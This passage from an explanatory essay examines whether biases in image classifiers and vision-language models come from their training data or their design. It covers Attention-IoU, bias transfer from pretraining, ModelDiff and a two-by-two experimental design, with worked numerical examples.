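2. The labels show no such association, or a weaker one.
3. Therefore, the model created the association, or the extra part of it.

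Chorna and colleagues interpret BAGEL's red edges this way, as does Soetan in calling ClinicalBERT's biases "model-generated". This conclusion follows only if the labels cover every relevant concept, the two measurements are comparable, and the model learned from no other data.

Any of these conditions can fail. The labels may record whether there is snow but not how deep it is, so a network can learn that deep snow goes with huskies even if snow is equally common with both animals. The measurements may not be comparable. For example, BAGEL's balanced weights turn a share of 0.30 into a probe average of 0.63. And a husky classifier that started out as an ImageNet classifier has also learned from more than a million other pictures.

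A more direct test is to change the training data, retrain the network and see whether the association changes too.

### Attention-IoU: a score for where a network looks

Serianni and colleagues used this test on faces, with a score called Attention-IoU. The score is computed from attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. A method called GradCAM makes each map by calculating how strongly each channel of the last convolutional layer affects the output, multiplying the channel's grid of activations by that amount, and adding up the grids.

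The score compares two maps of the same image. After scaling each map so that its values sum to 1,

score = Σ m₁m₂ / Σ [(m₁ + m₂)/2]²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two maps' values at the same position. Suppose an image has four areas, and the maps are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The numerator is 0.25 and the denominator is 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375, so the score is 0.67. Identical maps score 1, and maps that don't overlap score 0.

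The heatmap score compares the maps for two attributes, such as blond hair and gender. The mask score compares a map with the outline of something in the image, such as a bird or a nose. Both are averages over many images.

Serianni and colleagues first tested the mask score on Waterbirds, where they could choose how often the background matched the bird. They trained 20 networks at each level of bias and tested them on images where the background was unrelated to the bird. As the share of matching backgrounds in training rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21. The mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, so the networks were relying less on the bird. The paper describes the two declines as almost exactly proportional, but accuracy fell by 74% and the mask score by 42%, so the score shows the direction of a change in bias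 but doesn't measure the size of the bias.

### Blond hair and wavy hair

They then trained networks to predict all 40 attributes in a version of CelebA with outlines of facial features. The heatmap score with the attribute "Male" ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for wearing lipstick. To detect lipstick, the networks relied on the eyes, nose and hair as well as the mouth, much as they did for gender. For moustaches, the score was 0.94 in images labelled "not male" and 0.82 to 0.84 in the others, which suggests that the networks often ruled out a moustache by detecting a woman.

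The score was generally higher for attributes more strongly correlated with gender. Blond and wavy hair had similar correlations with "Male" (absolute phi coefficients of 0.34 and 0.37) but different heatmap scores (0.72 and 0.65). Those coefficients compare the networks' predictions, so the correlations in the labels may not be as similar.

To test whether the labels caused the overlap with gender, Serianni and colleagues removed different numbers of images from the four combinations of hair type and gender, creating training sets of equal size in which the correlation between the hair label and "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. The heatmap score closely followed the label correlation for wavy hair (Kendall correlation of 0.785) but showed no trend for blond hair (0.007).

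Serianni and colleagues suggest that blond hair and gender may share a hidden confounder, an unlabelled property related to both. Earlier studies of CelebA found unlabelled biases involving hair length and the visible area of hair. If such a confounder exists, rebalancing the dataset by gender may do little to reduce a blond hair classifier's bias, and the part of the bias that the labels can't explain would still come from the images.

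However, the hidden property could keep the score up only if it differed between blond and dark-haired people of the same gender. Suppose 80% of women and 10% of men have long hair, whatever its colour, and that women make up 90% of the people with blond hair and 50% of the others. Then 73% of blond people and 45% of the others have long hair. If the researcher removes images until both groups are half women, the figure is 45% for both. Hair length would no longer be associated with blond hair, so it couldn't keep the score up. Labelling hair length and balancing it too would test this.

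The maps for blond and wavy hair differed mainly around the eyes and nose, and this difference could also arise without a confounder. Eyebrows often show whether hair is blond but not whether it is wavy, so a network could use them to identify blond hair. Changing the gender mix would then leave the score the same.

The networks also predicted wavy hair less well, with an average precision (adjusted for base rates) of 0.80, compared with 0.96 for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues mention inconsistent labels as a possible reason, and such labels would make the maps for wavy hair less reliable. Using gender also improves a network's predictions more when the network recognises waves poorly, so its maps may depend more on how well gender predicts the label.

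A third possibility is that the overlap comes from ImageNet, on which all of these networks were pretrained. Removing images from CelebA doesn't change what a network learned in pretraining. But the networks for wavy hair had the same pretraining, so the pretraining would have to affect the two attributes differently. Repeating the experiment with networks trained from scratch would help settle this.

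The heatmap score can be misleading. Eyeglasses had a correlation of only 0.26 with gender but a heatmap score of 0.86. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the networks used different features in the same place, since glasses and cues to gender both appear around the eyes. To test this, they trained one set of networks on faces with glasses and another on faces without. When glasses covered the eyes, the networks recognised gender mainly from the mouth, so they weren't using the glasses themselves. The score was high because glasses and gender cues share a location, and the same could be true of blond hair.

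### Pretraining as a second source of data

Most image classifiers are pretrained on a large general dataset, then fine-tuned on a smaller one for a specific task. An association learned from the first dataset may survive fine-tuning. Comparing the final network only with its fine-tuning labels would then make the association seem to come from the model rather than from its training data.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain how this can happen using a linear classifier. For each training image, the change in the weights is proportional to

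(prediction − label) × x

where x is the list of the image's features. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning image, its weight never changes. Suppose pretraining gave "person in the picture" a weight of 1.5 towards "dog". Fine-tuning on pictures without people leaves this at 1.5, and the next picture with a person in it gets 1.5 added to its dog score.

They found the same effect in neural networks. In one experiment, they pretrained a network on COCO pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned it on pictures of dogs and cats without people. The final network was still highly sensitive to people. A label table for the fine-tuning set would have shown no association between dogs and people, because the set contained no people.

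Another experiment used biases already in ImageNet. A yellow circle makes an ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues added such circles to pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset whose ten classes don't include tennis balls. The circles skewed the predictions of networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but not those of networks trained only on CIFAR-10. This difference indicates that the bias came from the pretraining.

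Whether fine-tuning removes a bias depends on the fine-tuning data and on which layers can change. In a third experiment, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, so that networks learned to associate the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned the networks on pictures in which the square appeared equally often with every class. This removed the bias when all layers could change, but not when only the last layer could.

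Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They compared a network pretrained to recognise gender with three control networks pretrained to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They fine-tuned each network on 1,024 CelebA images to detect one of 11 attributes, and measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men. The gender network was more biased than all three controls for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased than the controls for the other seven.

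Pretraining mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender or hard to see, and when there were few fine-tuning images. The difference between the gender network and the control disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky also showed that changing the fine-tuning data can compensate for bias in a pretrained network. In one test set, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. A pretrained network fine-tuned on data with the same proportion had a false positive rate 46 points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share in the fine-tuning data to 30% reduced the gap to 27 points without lowering the AUROC of 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUROC 0.85. Giving more weight to existing images instead of collecting new ones also helped, but less.

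They attribute the disagreement with Salman and colleagues to the frozen layers in the earlier experiments. Frozen layers can't be the whole explanation, because the bias towards people in dog pictures persisted even when all layers could change. Removing the bias also requires fine-tuning data that include images that contradict it.

*Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* applies embedding association tests to six pretrained networks, before and after fine-tuning on Open Images. A positive score means the network embeds pictures of cars or surfboards closer to pictures of men, and pictures of fashion items closer to pictures of women.

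| Network | Cars, before | Cars, after | Surfboards, before | Surfboards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| ResNet50 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| BiT (larger version of ImageNet) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| SimCLR (trained without labels) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| MoCo (trained without labels) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.12 |

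After fine-tuning, all six networks significantly associated cars with men, including two that had not done so before. For surfboards, only BiT and CLIP kept the association. These two had learned from the largest datasets and started with the strongest associations. The paper concludes that they retained their biases, but they may instead have learned the car association again from Open Images. Training a network on Open Images from scratch would have helped to distinguish between these two explanations.

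The paper also ranks pairs of image sets by their similarity before and after fine-tuning, and correlates the two rankings. With COCO, this "bias transfer score" was 0.87 for CLIP and 0.07 for ResNet18. The published values are consistent with rankings of only nine pairs, so they are imprecise. A high score may also arise partly because almost any network would represent certain pairs as more alike than others.

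### The case for blaming the data and the case for blaming the design

Large comparisons of published models support the view that bias is mainly a data problem. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 embedding association tests on 131 CLIP models covering 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. The tests measured how strongly the models linked flowers, weapons or groups of people with pleasant things. In a regression, the choice of dataset predicted the effect sizes, while architecture, model size and dataset size were not significant predictors. Models trained on DFN, a heavily filtered collection, scored 0.61 higher than those trained on CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic word.

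Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, reached a similar conclusion with 194 models. The rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on a CelebA test with one bias and 0.05 on a test with several biases at once. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to accuracy on the group where a model did worst than model size was.

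Sarridis and Kompatsiaris found that curated datasets improved results by up to 25% over uncurated ones of similar size, while Ghate and colleagues found stronger associations in models trained on data filtered for performance. These findings can both be true because a model may make fewer mistakes on its worst group and still place some groups closer to pleasant words.

Neither study rules out an effect of model design. All of the CLIP models that Ghate and colleagues tested process text with transformers, and only 17 of the 131 use another kind of network for images, so the designs varied little. Nobody assigned datasets to architectures at random, so models with the same data may also share other training choices. A neural network chose the images in DFN, so an effect of that dataset can include the effect of an earlier model's design.

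Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* that model design choices also contribute to bias. Fixing the data requires knowing in advance which features cause the bias and having labels for those features and all their possible proxies, which is rarely feasible for large collections of images or text. Since the data will remain imperfect, the harm depends on how they interact with the model's design.

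Hooker's main examples are techniques that seem unrelated to bias. Compressing a network can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while increasing errors on rare groups. Training methods that protect privacy reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Networks also tend to learn rare and difficult examples late, so stopping training early affects those examples most. Hooker adds that calling bias a data problem lets people who design models treat it as someone else's responsibility.

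These examples are about unequal error rates, which differ from concept-class associations. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence about the associations themselves by comparing two training procedures on the same data. For each procedure, the researchers train many networks on random subsets of the training images and estimate how much each training image affects the answer for each test image. They then look for groups of test images for which the two procedures rely on different training images. A person inspects each group, guesses which feature matters, and adds that feature to other images to test the guess.

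In one comparison, training differed only in whether it used data augmentation, in this case random cropping and flipping of the images. Augmentation raised average accuracy from 81% to 89%. But with augmentation, overlaying a faint spider web on a picture raised the model's confidence in "spider" by 11 percentage points, compared with 1 point without it. The labels and original photographs were the same, so the difference came from the training procedure.

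In another comparison, on Waterbirds, pretraining on ImageNet removed one spurious association and introduced another. The networks trained from scratch associated yellow with landbirds, while the pretrained networks did not. The pretrained networks instead associated human faces in the background with landbirds. Adding a face raised their confidence in "landbird" by up to 4 points and had no significant effect on the networks trained from scratch.

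### Whether a bias can belong to the model alone

Before training, neither of a husky classifier's two outputs is connected to an animal. Random weights may make snow raise one score more than the other, but a different random seed could reverse this. Over many seeds, the association between snow and the husky output averages zero. A single network can keep an accidental association, but if the association has the same direction in every training run, that direction must come from some data.

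The training data that lead to a bias need not contain the association itself. Suppose snow is equally common in pictures of huskies and wolves, but most of the huskies are pale and most of the wolves are grey. A network that sees only blurred pictures may not be able to tell pale fur from snow, so it would call some snowy wolves huskies. The labels show no association between snow and huskies, and even a complete and accurate record of the snow wouldn't show one. The same network would not make this mistake if coat colours were balanced, and a network that saw sharper pictures might not make it even with the original mix of coat colours.

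Asking whether the data or the model caused a bias therefore makes little sense without naming an alternative to compare against. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of changing the design by training another network on the same data, while Serianni and colleagues trained the same network on other data to test the effect of changing the data. The controlled studies of amplification and the comparisons of data recipes for language models also each change either the data or the design.

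Changing only the data or only the model can't show that the other is responsible for a bias. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) studies models that take images and text but rely too heavily on the text. To show that this comes from the models and not from a particular dataset, the paper adds 160,000 human-written or human-checked captions to the fine-tuning data. The proposed remedy, a change to the training method, still improved the results. This is good evidence that the remedy works with more than one dataset. But the original data were still in the mixture, and a change to the training method can work even if the problem began in the data.

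### A two-by-two design

A researcher can separate the two influences by training two network designs on each of two datasets, which gives four combinations. In the pale fur example, one design receives blurred pictures and the other receives sharp ones. The datasets are the original photographs and a set with balanced coat colours. In both datasets, 30% of the photographs of each animal contain snow. The researcher then adds snow to the same test photographs of wolves for all four combinations, and records how many percentage points the share labelled "husky" rises for each.

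The table shows four invented patterns of results. The effect of the data is the average drop from switching to balanced coats, and the effect of the design is the average drop from switching to sharp pictures.

| Pattern | Blurred, original coats | Blurred, balanced coats | Sharp, original coats | Sharp, balanced coats | Effect of data | Effect of design | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
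| Only the data matter | 20 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the design matters | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Both matter separately | 20 | 12 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| The bias needs both | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The interaction is the effect of changing the data on the blurred network minus its effect on the sharp one. In the last row, it is (20 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 18. This is the pattern to expect if the network confuses pale fur with snow.

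A researcher who changed only the data for the blurred network would see the bias fall from 20 to 2 points and might attribute 90% of it to the data. Another researcher, who kept the original coats and changed only the design, would see the same fall and might attribute 90% of the bias to the model. These shares add up to 180% because the same 18 points are counted twice. Those points appear only when the original data and the blurred design are combined, so any division between the two depends on an arbitrary rule.

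Interactions are harder to detect than average effects. If results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the researcher trains five networks for each combination, an average effect must be at least about 2.8 points to stand out from chance, while an interaction must be at least about 5.7 points.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. If the four results were 40, 20, 20 and 10 points, balancing the coats would remove 20 points for one design and 10 for the other, an interaction of 10 points. But it would halve the bias for both, so there would be no interaction if the effect were measured as a ratio. As with measures of amplification, the researcher should choose the scale in advance.

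*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* uses a two-by-two design to study cognitive biases in language models, such as judging a treatment differently when its survival rate is described as a death rate. Training to follow instructions had changed its two main models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, in opposite ways. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects how a model judges an argument's logic, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models.

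Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data. To save computation, the researchers had fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, which might have limited the effect of the instruction data. However, the result was similar for two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, whose weights had all been fine-tuned.

The paper concludes that pretraining is the main cause of these biases. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text, so "pretraining" here covers both the data and the model's design. Separating their effects would require pretraining the same architecture on different text, which the paper describes as costly and unrealistic. Training the same architecture on different data is feasible for small image classifiers like those in the husky example.
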